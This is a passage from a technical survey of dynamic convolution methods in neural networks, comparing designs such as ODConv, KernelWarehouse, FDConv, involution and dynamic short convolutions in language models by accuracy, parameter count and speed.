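The nine position scales of a 3 × 3 kernel helped more than the hundreds of scales for either kind of channel. The position scales act on every filter at once, so if the centre scale is large and the rest are small, every filter mostly ignores neighbouring positions for that image. In DCD, changing all nine positions did worse than changing only the centre, but DCD added a new pattern to the kernel and had to give up channel capacity to do so. ODConv instead rescales a pattern that the network already has.

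Three more kernels added 33 million parameters and another 0.9 points, a much smaller gain per parameter than the first 3.2 points. On ResNet-50, ODConv with one kernel scored 78.0% with 28.6 million parameters. Squeeze-and-excitation scored 77.3% with about as many, and Chen and colleagues' layer scored 76.8% with 100.9 million.

Lowering the temperature over the first ten epochs improved the one-kernel ResNet-18 from 72.4% to 73.4%. Presumably, a high temperature keeps the scales nearly constant at first, so the network starts training almost as a static one. Competition between candidate kernels can't explain the improvement, since there is only one kernel.

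Despite its small size, ResNet-50 with one-kernel ODConv processed 294 images per second on a GPU, compared with 652 for the static network and 327 for Chen and colleagues' version. A layer can apply channel scales to the feature map and use one kernel for the whole batch, but position scales require a separate kernel for each image.

### Building many kernels from one store

Li and Yao kept the idea of mixing but applied it to smaller pieces. KernelWarehouse cuts each kernel into equal blocks, called cells, and builds every cell in a stage of the network from one shared store, the warehouse. If the store contains $n$ cells $e_1, \dots, e_n$, the layer computes cell $i$ as

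$$w_i(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij}(x)\,e_j$$

For example, the last stage of their ResNet-18 has three layers with 3 × 3 kernels and 512 input and output channels. Each kernel has nine cells, one per position, so the stage has to build 27 cells. Each cell is a 512 × 512 matrix.

The storage budget is $b = n/m$, where $n$ is the number of cells stored and $m$ is the number the stage has to build. With $b = 1$, the ResNet-18 stage stores 27 cells, which contain as many weights as its static kernels would, and each cell it builds is a mixture of all 27. At the same budget, the second stage of ResNet-50 builds 104 cells from 104 stored ones, whereas mixing 104 complete kernels in the usual way would multiply the stage's storage by 104. With $b = 4$, the ResNet-18 stage stores 108 cells. With $b = 1/4$, Li and Yao use smaller cells and build 108 of them from 27.

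At $b = 1$, the kernels have as many parameters as a static network's, but the generator is larger than usual because it has to output a separate set of $n$ mixing weights for every cell. In the ResNet-18 example, that is 9 × 27 = 243 numbers per layer instead of four. ResNet-18 grows only from 11.69 to 11.93 million parameters, but MobileNetV2 grows from 3.50 to 5.17 million.

The gain in accuracy depends on cutting the kernels into cells. Without this step, the ResNet-18 network with $b = 1$ scored 70.5%, within 0.1 points of a static network. It scored 74.3% when the cells in each layer shared a store, and 74.8% when the cells in a whole stage did. Most of the gain therefore comes from sharing within a layer.

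### Mixing weights below zero

Softmax, which works well for four whole kernels, does badly in KernelWarehouse. Its weights are positive and sum to 1, so every cell would be an average of the same stored cells, and averages of a common set tend to resemble one another. Li and Yao instead divide each of the generator's scores $z_{i1}, \dots, z_{in}$ by the sum of their absolute values, $S_i = |z_{i1}| + \dots + |z_{in}|$. The mixing weights are

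$$\alpha_{ij} = (1-\tau)\,\frac{z_{ij}}{S_i} + \tau\,\beta_{ij}$$

The first term keeps the sign of each score. Scores of 3, −1 and 0 give weights of 0.75, −0.25 and 0, so the layer can subtract one stored cell from another. The absolute values of the weights sum to 1, but the weights themselves sum to 0.5 here and can sum to anything from −1 to 1.

The second term matters only early in training, because $\tau$ falls from 1 to 0 over the first 10 or 20 epochs, depending on the recipe. At a budget of 1 or more, each cell $i$ has a different stored cell assigned to it, and $\beta_{ij}$ is 1 for that stored cell and 0 for the rest. Each cell therefore starts as a copy of its assigned stored cell, and the network at first behaves much like a static one. At smaller budgets, there are too few stored cells to assign one to every cell, and the cells without one start at zero.

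Both parts of the function help. At $b = 1$, ResNet-18 scored 74.8% with the full function and 73.4% without the initial assignment. Replacing negative scores with zero gave 72.7%, the same as softmax, which suggests that the important difference from softmax is that scores can be negative.

### Accuracy and speed at different budgets

The table gives ResNet-18's ImageNet accuracy at each budget under two training recipes. The longer recipe also uses much stronger image distortions.

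| Budget | Parameters (millions) | 100 epochs (%) | 300 epochs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static network | 11.69 | 70.25 | 70.44 |
| 1/4 | 4.08 | | 72.73 |
| 1/2 | 7.43 | 72.81 | 73.33 |
| 1 | 11.93 | 73.67 | 74.77 |
| 2 | 23.24 | 74.03 | 75.19 |
| 4 | 45.86 | 74.16 | 76.05 |

Li and Yao used the longer training recipe for their two headline results, a gain of 5.61 points at a budget of 4 and a gain of 2.29 points for a network 65.1% smaller than the static one. The first gain drops to 3.91 points with 100 epochs of training, barely more than ODConv's 3.72 with a similar number of parameters. The longer recipe hardly helps the static ResNet-18, which may be too small to benefit from the stronger distortions, but it adds almost two points to the largest dynamic version.

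Gains are smaller in stronger networks. Under the longer recipe, a budget of 4 raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 78.4% to 81.1%, and a budget of 1 raised ConvNeXt-Tiny's from 82.1% to 82.6%. The method also works on the linear layers of vision transformers. It raised DeiT-Tiny's accuracy from 72.1% to 76.5%, while increasing its size from 5.7 to 20.4 million parameters. A static DeiT-Small reaches 79.8% with 22.1 million parameters, so a larger static transformer is the better choice when storage is the only constraint.

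KernelWarehouse saves storage at the expense of speed. Li and Yao timed ResNet-50 on an NVIDIA TITAN X graphics card, 100 images at a time:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Images per second |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 25.56 | 647.0 |
| Chen and colleagues' layer, 4 kernels | 100.88 | 322.7 |
| ODConv, 4 kernels | 90.67 | 142.3 |
| KernelWarehouse, $b = 1/2$ | 17.64 | 227.8 |
| KernelWarehouse, $b = 1$ | 28.05 | 265.4 |
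| KernelWarehouse, $b = 4$ | 102.02 | 191.1 |

The smallest network is slower than the one with $b = 1$ because blending its weights takes more arithmetic. Blending takes $n/(HW)$ times as many multiply-adds as the convolution that follows, just as it takes $K/(HW)$ times as many with $K$ whole kernels. To reach $b = 1/2$, Li and Yao cut the kernels into four times as many cells as at $b = 1$ and store twice as many cells. Each cell is a quarter of the size, so the number of stored parameters halves, but each weight is a sum of twice as many products.

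They don't report multiply-adds, but we can estimate them from the cell counts. In the last stage of ResNet-18, the feature maps have 49 positions, so with 108 stored cells, blending takes 2.2 times as much arithmetic as convolution. Over the whole network, blending takes about 0.4 billion multiply-adds at $b = 1$ and 1.5 billion at $b = 4$, compared with 1.8 billion for the static network, so the usual claim that dynamic convolution adds almost no arithmetic doesn't hold here.

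A network with fewer stored parameters can still need more memory to train. With $b = 1/2$, a dynamic ResNet-50 has 31% fewer parameters than the static version, but training it took 23.3 GB per GPU instead of 11.1 GB.

### Splitting one kernel by frequency

*Frequency Dynamic Convolution for Dense Image Prediction* introduces FDConv to address the similarity between candidate kernels. In ODConv, the four candidates in a layer had cosine similarities above 0.88, where 1 means two kernels differ only in scale.

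FDConv stores only as many numbers as one kernel contains and makes 64 kernels from them. It treats the numbers as Fourier coefficients, each giving the strength of one wave pattern, and arranges them in a grid with $kC_{in}$ rows and $kC_{out}$ columns for $k \times k$ kernels. It then sorts them from slow to fast waves and divides them into 64 groups. To make one kernel, it sets all other groups to zero and applies the inverse Fourier transform $\mathcal F^{-1}$, which adds up the waves. Finally, it mixes the 64 kernels using generated weights. Because the transform is linear,

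$$\sum_i \pi_i(x)\,\mathcal F^{-1}(P_i) = \mathcal F^{-1}\Big(\sum_i \pi_i(x)\,P_i\Big)$$

where $P_i$ is the grid with only group $i$ filled in. The layer therefore works like an equaliser on a stereo, with each mixing weight turning one frequency band of a single stored kernel up or down.

The paper reports that the resulting kernels have zero cosine similarity. The construction guarantees this, since no two kernels contain the same wave, so it isn't evidence that training has found 64 useful patterns. In a 1 × 1 convolution, the grid contains only channels, so the frequencies describe how weights vary from one channel to the next and have no direct connection with coarse or fine detail in the image.

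FDConv also generates a scale for each kernel weight and, for four frequency bands, strengths that can vary across the image. The complete design adds 3.6 million parameters to ResNet-50. The next table shows its object detection results with Faster R-CNN, a standard detector. The ODConv rows come from the ODConv paper, whose static detector has the same score and size.

| Backbone | Added parameters (millions) | Added multiply-adds (billions) | Detection (mAP) |
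|---|---|---|---|
| Static ResNet-50 | | | 37.2 |
| DCD | 4.3 | 0.13 | 38.1 |
| ODConv, 1 kernel | 3.1 | 0.11 | 39.0 |
| ODConv, 4 kernels | 65.1 | 0.35 | 39.2 |
| FDConv | 3.6 | 1.8 | 39.4 |

FDConv's own comparison includes only the four-kernel version of ODConv, which makes the saving in parameters look large. FDConv scores 0.4 points higher than the one-kernel version, but it is slightly larger and needs 1.8 billion more operations, less than 1% of the detector's total. Its advantage over the static network is more consistent. It also improved a detector based on Swin-T, a vision transformer, from 42.7 to 44.5 mAP.

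Redundant kernels also limit logic gate networks, which use Boolean gates such as AND and XOR instead of multiplication and whose kernels are small trees of gates. In *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) counted how many truth-table entries differ between pairs of kernels. The average fell from 3.05 to 1.86 as they raised the base number of kernels per layer from 128 to 512. When they divided the kernels into groups and used the input to select one group, the average was 4.89 at the same total width, and accuracy on small photographs also improved. Most of the added diversity was in the first level of gates, so their final design selects only those gates by input and shares the rest of each tree across groups.

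### Sharing a kernel between layers

*KernelDNA* reduces storage further by letting several layers of the same shape share one "parent" kernel $W$. Layer $l$ adapts it using three sets of scales:

$$W^{(l)}(x) = W \odot \beta^{(l)}(x) \odot (1 + \alpha_f^{(l)}) \odot (1 + \alpha_s^{(l)})$$

Here $\odot$ means elementwise multiplication. Only $\beta$, which has one scale per input channel, depends on the image. The scales $\alpha_f$ for output channels and $\alpha_s$ for kernel positions are static. With 256 channels and 3 × 3 kernels, a layer that reuses a parent stores 265 static scales and a generator with 32,768 weights. Together, these are less than 6% of the parameters its own kernel would need.

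The layer loses little speed because it applies $\beta$ to the feature map rather than the kernel. On an NVIDIA RTX 4090, MobileNetV2 with KernelDNA processed 6,260 images per second, compared with 6,323 for the static network.

KernelDNA's reported accuracy is harder to explain. With it, ResNet-18 reached 74.23% using 9.24 million parameters, slightly better than with four-kernel ODConv, which uses almost five times as many. Yet KernelDNA's only input-dependent part is a form of squeeze-and-excitation computed from the layer's input. In the ODConv ablation, generated scales for input channels gave 72.07% on the same network. The static scales can't make an unshared kernel more expressive, because training could build them into the kernel. The other two percentage points would have to come from a regularising effect of sharing, from the batch normalisation that KernelDNA adds to its generator,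 or from differences in training. An independent replication that tested sharing and channel scales separately would help settle this.

### The designs on one backbone

Most of these designs have results for full-width MobileNetV2 on ImageNet. Because the speed tests used different graphics cards and batch sizes, the last column gives each network's images per second as a percentage of the static network's in the same test.

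| Design | Source of results | Parameters (millions) | Multiply-adds (millions) | Accuracy (%) | Speed (% of static) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | ODConv paper | 3.50 | 300.8 | 71.65 | 100 |
| CondConv, 8 kernels | ODConv paper | 22.88 | 318.1 | 74.13 | 74 |
| Chen and colleagues, 4 kernels | ODConv paper | 12.40 | 317.1 | 74.94 | 63 |
| DCD | ODConv paper | 5.72 | 318.4 | 74.18 | 60 |
| ODConv, 1 kernel | ODConv paper | 4.94 | 311.8 | 74.84 | 71 |
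| ODConv, 4 kernels | ODConv paper | 11.52 | 327.1 | 75.42 | 42 |
| Static | Li and Yao | 3.50 | | 72.02 | 100 |
| KernelWarehouse, $b = 1/2$ | Li and Yao | 2.65 | | 72.59 | 66 |
| KernelWarehouse, $b = 1$ | Li and Yao | 5.17 | | 74.68 | 57 |
| KernelWarehouse, $b = 4$ | Li and Yao | 11.38 | | 75.92 | 56 |
| KernelDNA | KernelDNA paper | 3.14 | | 75.51 | 99 |

If KernelDNA's accuracy is confirmed, it is by far the best choice here. Among the other designs, ODConv with one kernel has the best balance of accuracy, size and speed. Its accuracy is within 0.1 points of that of Chen and colleagues' four-kernel layer, and it runs faster with 40% of the parameters. KernelWarehouse is the best choice for the highest accuracy at about 11 million parameters.

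Differences of a few tenths of a point between sources mean little, because the training settings differ. The ODConv paper and Li and Yao both used 150 epochs of training without mixup or label smoothing, but Li and Yao started with twice the learning rate, and their static network scored 0.4 points higher. Their figures for ODConv and for Chen and colleagues' layer are identical to those in the ODConv paper, so they probably copied them rather than retraining those networks at the higher rate. KernelDNA broadly follows Li and Yao's settings. Li and colleagues trained DCD for 300 epochs with mixup and label smoothing and got 75.2%, one point above its score in the table. On one core of a server processor, the DCD network took 163 milliseconds per image, compared with 146 for the static one.

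## Generating a separate kernel for every position

Most of the layers described so far apply one generated kernel across the whole image, so the filter that suits a patch of sky also has to process the face in front of it. A layer can instead generate a kernel for each pixel, or for each word of a text, and use it only there. SGDC does this for medical images. In a common form, each channel has its own small filter at each position, and the layer computes

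$$y_p = \sum_{\delta} w_\delta(x_p) \odot x_{p+\delta}$$

Here $x_p$ is the list of activations (the numbers in the feature map) at position $p$, $\delta$ runs over the offsets within the kernel, and $\odot$ multiplies channel by channel. The generator takes $x_p$ and returns the weights $w_\delta$ for that position.

Some older networks used "locally connected" layers, which also have a different kernel at each position but store all of them. Such a layer works for only one image size, and what it learns about one corner of the image doesn't transfer to another. A generator avoids both problems because it uses the same static weights everywhere. It also preserves translation equivariance, except near the edges. Shifting the image shifts the activations, the kernels generated from them, and therefore the output.

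### Why the generated weights outnumber the activations

The complete kernel of a 3 × 3 convolution with 256 input and 256 output channels has 589,824 weights and produces 256 output numbers at each position. Generating a separate kernel for each position of a 14 × 14 feature map would take 115.6 million weights, although the feature map has only 50,176 activations.

Mixing stored kernels doesn't solve this, because when every position has its own mixing weights, blending $K$ candidates takes $K$ times as much arithmetic as the convolution itself.

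Designers therefore usually leave channel mixing to ordinary 1 × 1 convolutions before and after this layer. Each channel then needs only a $D \times D$ filter. If $S$ channels share a filter, the layer generates $D^2/S$ weights per activation.

| Generated at each position | Weights per position | Weights per activation |
|---|---|---|
| Complete 3 × 3 kernel | 589,824 | 2,304 |
| One 3 × 3 filter per channel | 2,304 | 9 |
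| One 7 × 7 filter per 16 channels | 784 | 3.1 |
| One 3 × 3 filter per 16 channels | 144 | 0.56 |
| One 3 × 3 filter for all channels | 9 | 0.04 |

*Decoupled Dynamic Filter Networks* (2021) instead combines a filter generated for each position with one generated for each channel. In the example, this requires (196 + 256) × 9 = 4,068 generated weights for the whole feature map, compared with 451,584 when every channel at every position has a separate filter.

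### Predicting the next frame of a video

De Brabandere and colleagues used what they called dynamic local filtering to predict video. The generator, a convolutional network with a recurrent connection, takes the frames so far and outputs a 9 × 9 filter for every pixel, which the layer applies to the latest frame. A softmax encourages most of the 81 weights in each filter to be close to zero, so each predicted pixel comes from only a few pixels of the previous frame. If an object is moving two pixels to the right per frame, the correct filter puts its weight two pixels to the left of the centre.

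They kept the size manageable by filtering a single channel. Even so, a 64 × 64 frame needs 331,776 generated weights for 4,096 pixels.

On Moving MNIST, a dataset of videos in which two handwritten digits bounce around a square, the network predicted ten frames from the previous ten. It had 637,361 stored parameters and an error of 285.2 (cross-entropy, lower is better). An earlier recurrent network with fully connected layers had 142.7 million parameters and an error of 341.2. The newer design is built on the assumption that the next frame is a rearrangement of the last one, and the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of this assumption from that of generating filters.

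The assumption that a new frame only rearranges the pixels of an earlier one fails when the brightness changes. For a video filmed from a car on a motorway, De Brabandere and colleagues had to add a generated brightness offset for each pixel, because rearranging a bright frame cannot show the car entering a tunnel. They also trained a network to predict the right-hand view of a stereo camera from the left-hand one, using 13-pixel horizontal filters. The average displacement in each filter gave a rough map of depth, although the training data had no depth labels.

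### One filter per word

Wu, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Pay Less Attention with Lightweight and Dynamic Convolutions*, replaced the self-attention layers of a transformer with a convolution along the text. At each word, a generator produces one filter from that word's activations alone. The filter's weights, normalized by a softmax, set how much the layer takes from each nearby word. Zhu and colleagues separated attention scores into four parts. In their terms, dynamic convolution is attention that depends only on the query's content and the relative position, with a weight of zero outside the window.

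Sharing filters between channels makes it practical to generate a separate kernel for every position. With 1,024 channels and a window of seven words, a complete kernel has 7,340,032 weights, while a kernel with one filter per channel has 7,168. Wu and colleagues divided the channels into 16 groups with one filter each, which leaves 112 weights to generate per word. Their generator is a single linear map with 1,024 × 112 = 114,688 stored weights. A linear generator for the complete kernel would need 7.5 billion.

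The table compares the dynamic layer with a static version and with self-attention. The self-attention scores in the first two rows are the best published at the time. The other rows use baselines that Wu and colleagues trained. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Task | Static filters | Dynamic filters | Self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German (BLEU) | 28.9 | 29.7 | 29.3 |
| English–French (BLEU) | 43.1 | 43.2 | 43.2 |
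| German–English, small dataset (BLEU) | 34.8 | 35.2 | 34.4 |
| Chinese–English (BLEU) | 24.3 | 24.4 | 23.8 |
| News summaries (Rouge-L) | 36.5 | 36.7 | 36.4 |

In a separate comparison on English–German validation data, static filters did nearly as well as dynamic filters, scoring 26.6 against 26.9. Each design was run three times, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Self-attention also scored 26.9 but translated 52 sentences per second, compared with 63 for dynamic filters.

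These tasks suit a layer with a limited window. Restricting self-attention to windows of at most 31 words didn't lower its score, so the translation models gained little from distant words. The dynamic models also kept ordinary attention between the source sentence and the translation, where Zhu and colleagues found that comparing contents matters most. In language modelling, the dynamic model matched self-attention (a perplexity of 26.67 against 26.73), but the dataset consisted of shuffled single sentences, so neither model could use context from earlier sentences.

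Training diverged when Wu and colleagues removed the softmax. It also diverged when they took the weights' absolute values and divided them by their sum, so making the weights positive and sum to 1 isn't enough to keep training stable. A sigmoid kept training stable and scored 26.6, and dividing the weights by the square root of their summed squares scored 26.8.

In principle, the layer's computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text, while that of self-attention grows faster. But the software available in 2019 had no fast routine for the layer, so Wu and colleagues copied the generated filters into a matrix with one row and one column per word, mostly filled with zeros, and used ordinary matrix multiplication. This was faster for short texts but lost the theoretical advantage for long ones.

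### Involution

Li, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Involution*, built image networks around the same kind of layer. Involution reverses two features of a static convolution: each position gets its own kernel, and many channels share it. The generator has two linear layers with batch normalisation and an activation function between them:

$$w(x_p) = W_1\,\sigma(W_0\,x_p)$$

In the standard version, $W_0$ reduces the number of activations to a quarter, and $W_1$ produces a 7 × 7 filter for each group of 16 channels. With 256 channels, the generator stores 16,384 + 50,176 = 66,560 weights, about a ninth as many as a static 3 × 3 convolution. Generating the filters takes about five times as many multiply-adds as applying them, but the two steps together still take far fewer than the static convolution, which mixes all the channels.

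Li, Hu and colleagues replaced the 3 × 3 convolutions of ResNets with involution and called the result RedNet. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet.

| Layers | ResNet accuracy (%) | RedNet accuracy (%) | ResNet parameters (millions) | RedNet parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 73.6 | 75.9 | 13.7 | 9.2 |
| 50 | 76.8 | 78.4 | 25.6 | 15.5 |
| 101 | 78.5 | 79.1 | 44.6 | 25.6 |
| 152 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 60.2 | 34.0 |

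The gain in accuracy disappears as the networks get deeper, but the saving in parameters remains. Much of the 50-layer gain comes from the larger window. With 3 × 3 filters, a RedNet-50 whose first layers were ordinary convolutions scored 76.9%, almost the same as the ResNet. Enlarging the filters to 7 × 7 raised its accuracy to 77.7%, and using involution in the first layers too raised it to 78.4%. Generating a filter per position therefore let the network match the ResNet's accuracy with far fewer parameters and made large windows practical, but it did little for accuracy at equal window size.

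Larger windows may also explain why involution helped most with large objects in other tasks. When Li, Hu and colleagues also used it in the part of the network that combines feature maps of different sizes, the average overlap score for labelling the pixels of street scenes rose from 74.5 to 79.2. The score rose from 58.6 to 82.1 for trucks and from 39.4 to 56.9 for walls, but it improved little for small objects such as traffic lights.

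Sharing filters between 16 channels lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points compared with one filter per channel, and halved the number of parameters. Sharing one filter between all the channels lowered accuracy by another 1.2 points.

RedNet-50 does a third less arithmetic than ResNet-50, but it was slower on a graphics card, taking 14.3 milliseconds per image against 11.4. On a server processor it was about four times as fast, taking 211 milliseconds against 895. Something other than arithmetic probably slowed ResNet-50 there, because ResNet-101 does almost twice as much arithmetic and took only 967 milliseconds on the same processor.

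Li, Hu and colleagues, unlike Wu and colleagues, got their best results without a softmax or sigmoid on the generated weights. Adding either lowered accuracy by more than a point, which they attribute to the narrower range of possible filters. For example, a filter with only positive weights can't subtract one pixel from its neighbour, so it can't detect an edge. The batch normalisation in their generator may have kept training stable, since Wu and colleagues' generator has nothing similar, but neither group tested this.

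### Attentive convolution and competing weights

In *Attentive Convolution*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that CondConv, ODConv, involution and related designs need too much computation or too many parameters and scale too poorly to serve as a network's main operation, so most remain add-ons. They consider it a deeper fault that these designs lack what they call lateral inhibition, a term from the study of vision for neurons suppressing their neighbours. The softmax in self-attention has a similar effect because giving more weight to one position takes weight away from the others. They argue that without such competition, a layer responds diffusely and can't suppress irrelevant signals.

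The complaint about computational demands is consistent with the memory and speed measurements for kernel mixing and ODConv. The complaint about competition is less convincing as a general account. Chen and colleagues' softmax creates competition between candidate kernels, not between positions. The filters of De Brabandere and colleagues and of Wu and colleagues do have a softmax over positions, and adding one to involution made it less accurate.

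Yu and colleagues' layer, ATConv, computes 3 × 3 kernels from the wider context of the image, then adjusts them with a step modelled on classical image descriptors, which respond to differences between neighbouring pixels. A network built from these layers reached 84.4% accuracy on ImageNet with 27 million parameters, 2.3 points above the static ConvNeXt-Tiny with 29 million. Yu and colleagues also replaced every self-attention layer in SiT-XL/2, an image generator. After 400,000 training steps, this lowered FID, a measure of how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, by 0.15, and the model produced images faster. These results are evidence against the claim that dynamic convolutions can't be a network's main operation, at least for images.

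### "The old can opener" and "the old can swim"

Most language models after 2019 kept self-attention, and few used dynamic convolution. In *Dynamic Short Convolutions Improve Transformers*, Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues (2026) keep self-attention and add dynamic convolution to it. Each filter covers only the current token (a word or part of a word) and the three before it.

They motivate this with the phrases "the old can opener" and "the old can swim". In the first, "can opener" is a unit that "old" describes. In the second, "the old" are people and "can" is a verb. The first three words are identical, and only the last one shows how to group them. At the last word, a static filter computes

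$$y = w_0 \odot x_{\text{last}} + w_1 \odot x_{\text{can}} + w_2 \odot x_{\text{old}} + w_3 \odot x_{\text{the}}$$

These language models process words from left to right, so the activations for "the", "old" and "can" are the same in both phrases. Changing "opener" to "swim" therefore changes only the first term, and the filter adds the same mixture of the earlier words. If the last word sets the weights, the layer can give "can" a large weight when that word is "opener" and combine the words differently when it is "swim". Self-attention can also learn such groupings over several layers, but it has no built-in bias towards neighbouring words.

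Sieberling and colleagues turned the idea into an artificial task. A model receives key-value pairs and must output the right value when a key appears again. Each key has one to three symbols, followed by a marker that gives its length. One key might be "abc" and another "bc", so the model must look back three symbols after one marker and two after the other. Among single-layer transformers of the same size, those with dynamic filters were more accurate than those with static filters or none.

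On a standard set of six small diagnostic tasks, the average score was 0.71 without convolutions, 0.79 with static filters and 0.82 with dynamic ones. Most of the dynamic filters' advantage came from recalling keys and values of varying length, where the scores were 0.30, 0.51 and 0.73. Static filters did better at memorising fixed facts (0.86 against 0.80).

### Low-rank and head-wise generators

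For activations with 2,048 channels and a filter with four taps (one weight per channel for each of four tokens), every token needs 4 × 2,048 = 8,192 generated weights. A single linear layer that produces them has 2,048 × 8,192 = 16.8 million parameters. The 1.8-billion-parameter model has 32 layers, each with three such filters, for the queries, keys and values of self-attention. Generating every filter this way would add 1.6 billion parameters, almost doubling the model's size.

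The low-rank generator first compresses the 2,048 activations to $R$ numbers, $z_1$ to $z_R$, and expands these into the filter weights. At rank $R = 52$ it stores

$$2{,}048 \times 52 + 52 \times 8{,}192 = 532{,}480$$

weights, or 0.53 million. Written out, the filter for token $t$ is

$$w^{(t)} = b + \sum_{r=1}^{R} z_r^{(t)}\,U_r$$

where $b$ and each $U_r$ are stored filters with 8,192 weights. This is kernel mixing again, with 52 candidates, a static kernel added to the mixture, and new mixing weights for every token. There is no softmax, so the mixing weights can be negative. Storing 52 candidates is affordable because each is so small. Sieberling and colleagues set all the $U_r$ to zero at the start, so training begins with an ordinary static convolution.

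The head-wise generator saves storage by sharing filters between channels, as Wu and colleagues did. If every 32 neighbouring channels share a filter, there are 64 filters with four taps each, and a direct linear generator needs 2,048 × 256 = 524,288 weights, almost the same as the low-rank generator. The head-wise generator can set each of its 64 filters independently, while the low-rank generator gives all 2,048 channels their own filters but can vary them along only 52 dimensions.

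### Results in language models

Sieberling and colleagues trained models from scratch on web text, using 15 billion tokens for models with about 0.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens for those with about 1.8 billion. In the rows marked "matched", they widened other layers to give the model as many parameters as the dynamic versions. The last column is the average accuracy on 11 tests of common sense and reading.

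| Model | Perplexity, 0.3B | Perplexity, 1.8B | Test accuracy, 1.8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 19.12 | 11.71 | 58.4 |
| Plain transformer, widened | 18.99 | 11.67 | 58.2 |
| Static convolution, matched | 18.63 | 11.44 | 59.0 |
| Dynamic, head-wise | 18.22 | 11.41 | 58.5 |
| Dynamic, low-rank | 18.01 | 11.24 | 59.7 |
| Dynamic, low-rank, after every linear layer | 17.42 | 10.95 | 60.7 |

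At 1.8 billion parameters, the static convolution accounted for more than half of the drop in perplexity from 11.71 to 11.24. Making the filters dynamic lowered perplexity by a further 1.7%, compared with 3.3% in the smaller models. At this size, the head-wise version was barely better than the static one. Placing low-rank filters after every linear layer helped more than any other change. It added no more parameters than using them on queries, keys and values, because the filters had rank 16 instead of 52.

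The method also worked in other kinds of models. In a mixture of experts with 6.8 billion parameters, perplexity was 9.86 without convolutions, 9.74 with static ones and 9.58 with low-rank dynamic ones. Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, two relatives of linear attention, normally include static short convolutions. Replacing these with low-rank dynamic filters at matched size lowered perplexity from 19.26 to 18.72 in Mamba-2 and from 18.74 to 17.95 in Gated DeltaNet, improvements about as large as the difference between the two architectures.

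An ablation on the 0.3-billion-parameter model suggests that the explanation about "the old can opener" accounts for only part of the gain. Filters with a single tap, which can't combine neighbouring words, lowered perplexity from 19.12 to 18.42. Two taps gave 18.17, three 18.08 and four 18.10. About two thirds of the gain therefore came from letting each token rescale its own channels, much as squeeze-and-excitation does for a whole image, and the rest came from using neighbouring words. A very low rank was also enough for most of the benefit, since perplexity was 18.26 with rank 4, 18.10 with rank 16 and 17.85 with rank 128.

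Lower perplexity did not always mean better retrieval. RULER tests whether a model can find and combine facts planted in a long text, in this case 4,096 tokens. The plain 1.8-billion-parameter transformer scored 42.5%. It scored 40.1% with low-rank filters on queries, keys and values, 46.1% with low-rank filters after every linear layer, and 46.4% with a static convolution. The mixture-of-experts model scored 50.7% with low-rank filters, compared with 48.2% without convolutions and 47.3% with static ones. Scores on individual RULER tasks vary so much between these models that one training run of each is not enough to tell whether dynamic filters help or hurt retrieval.

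Sieberling and colleagues also fitted curves of loss against training compute for five model sizes, from 150 million to 2 billion parameters. They estimate that a plain transformer needs 1.33 times as much compute to match one with dynamic filters on its queries, keys and values, and 1.60 times as much to match one with filters after every linear layer. Because the plain transformer has no convolutions, both figures include the benefit that static filters would bring.

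### Keeping the generated weights on the chip

Applying a filter with four taps takes very little arithmetic, so most of the time is spent moving data. Sieberling and colleagues timed their layer on four texts of 4,096 tokens with 2,048 channels. Stored as 16-bit numbers, the activations take up 67 MB and the generated weights 268 MB. Straightforward code computes all the weights, writes them to the graphics card's main memory and then reads them back to apply them. On the H100 card they used, which can move at most 3.35 terabytes per second, the write and the read each take at least 80 microseconds.

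A fused GPU kernel (here "kernel" means a small program that runs on the graphics card) combines the last step of generating the weights with the convolution:

1. It loads a block of activations into the fast memory on the chip, with the $R$ compressed numbers for each token and the matching part of the stored filters $U_r$.
2. It multiplies the compressed numbers by the stored filters to get the filter weights for that block.
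3. It immediately multiplies the weights by the activations and adds up the four taps.
4. It writes only the result to main memory.

The program never holds the full set of generated weights in main memory. At rank 16, it reads less than 1 MB of compressed numbers and stored filters instead of 268 MB of weights. The forward and backward passes together took 0.24 milliseconds, compared with 0.95 milliseconds for the fastest version that PyTorch's compiler produced from ordinary code and 0.16 milliseconds for a highly optimised static convolution.

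The head-wise generator can use a simpler program. With 16 channels per filter, the weights shrink to 17 MB, and reading them from main memory adds little time. The program took 0.14 milliseconds, slightly less than the static convolution. This version is easier to run fast than the other, but it improved the language model less.

Complete models slowed down more than these single-layer timings might suggest. The larger model trained about 8% slower with dynamic filters on queries, keys and values, compared with about 6% slower with static ones. With filters after every linear layer, it trained about 22% slower. These slowdowns reduce the compute advantages of 1.33 and 1.60 times to training-time advantages of roughly 1.2 to 1.3 times, so the more accurate variant saves little extra time until someone writes faster code for it.

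### Dynamic filters in Jet-Nemotron

Gu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Jet-Nemotron*, had already used dynamic convolution in a language model. They started from a trained transformer and replaced most of its self-attention layers with a form of linear attention to make it produce long texts faster. Their layer adds generated convolution filters to Gated DeltaNet. The filter generator compresses the activations to an eighth of their number, applies an activation function and outputs the filter weights.

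They tested the layer against plain Gated DeltaNet, which uses static filters:

| | Gated DeltaNet | With dynamic filters |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU, %) | 55.6 | 56.3 |
| Mathematics (%) | 32.3 | 32.8 |
| Retrieval (%) | 69.3 | 69.9 |
| Common sense (%) | 58.7 | 58.5 |
| Tokens generated per second | 2,980 | 2,885 |

The gains from the generated filters are small. Gu and colleagues later added 1.8 points on MMLU and 2.1 in mathematics, at the same speed, by adjusting the number and size of the attention heads. The paper's speedup of up to 53.6 times over another small language model comes from removing most of the self-attention, and the generated filters slightly reduce that speedup.

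Gu and colleagues applied the filters only to the values because they found little benefit in applying them to queries or keys, where they could even remove the static filters. Sieberling and colleagues also got the largest gain from the values when they tried each alone, with a perplexity of 18.56, against 18.69 for queries and 18.83 for keys. But filtering all three lowered it to 18.10. The results may differ because Gu and colleagues adapted a model whose other layers had already learned to work with unfiltered queries and keys, while Sieberling and colleagues trained theirs with the filters from the start.

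## Predicting the weights of a whole module from an example, a task or a document

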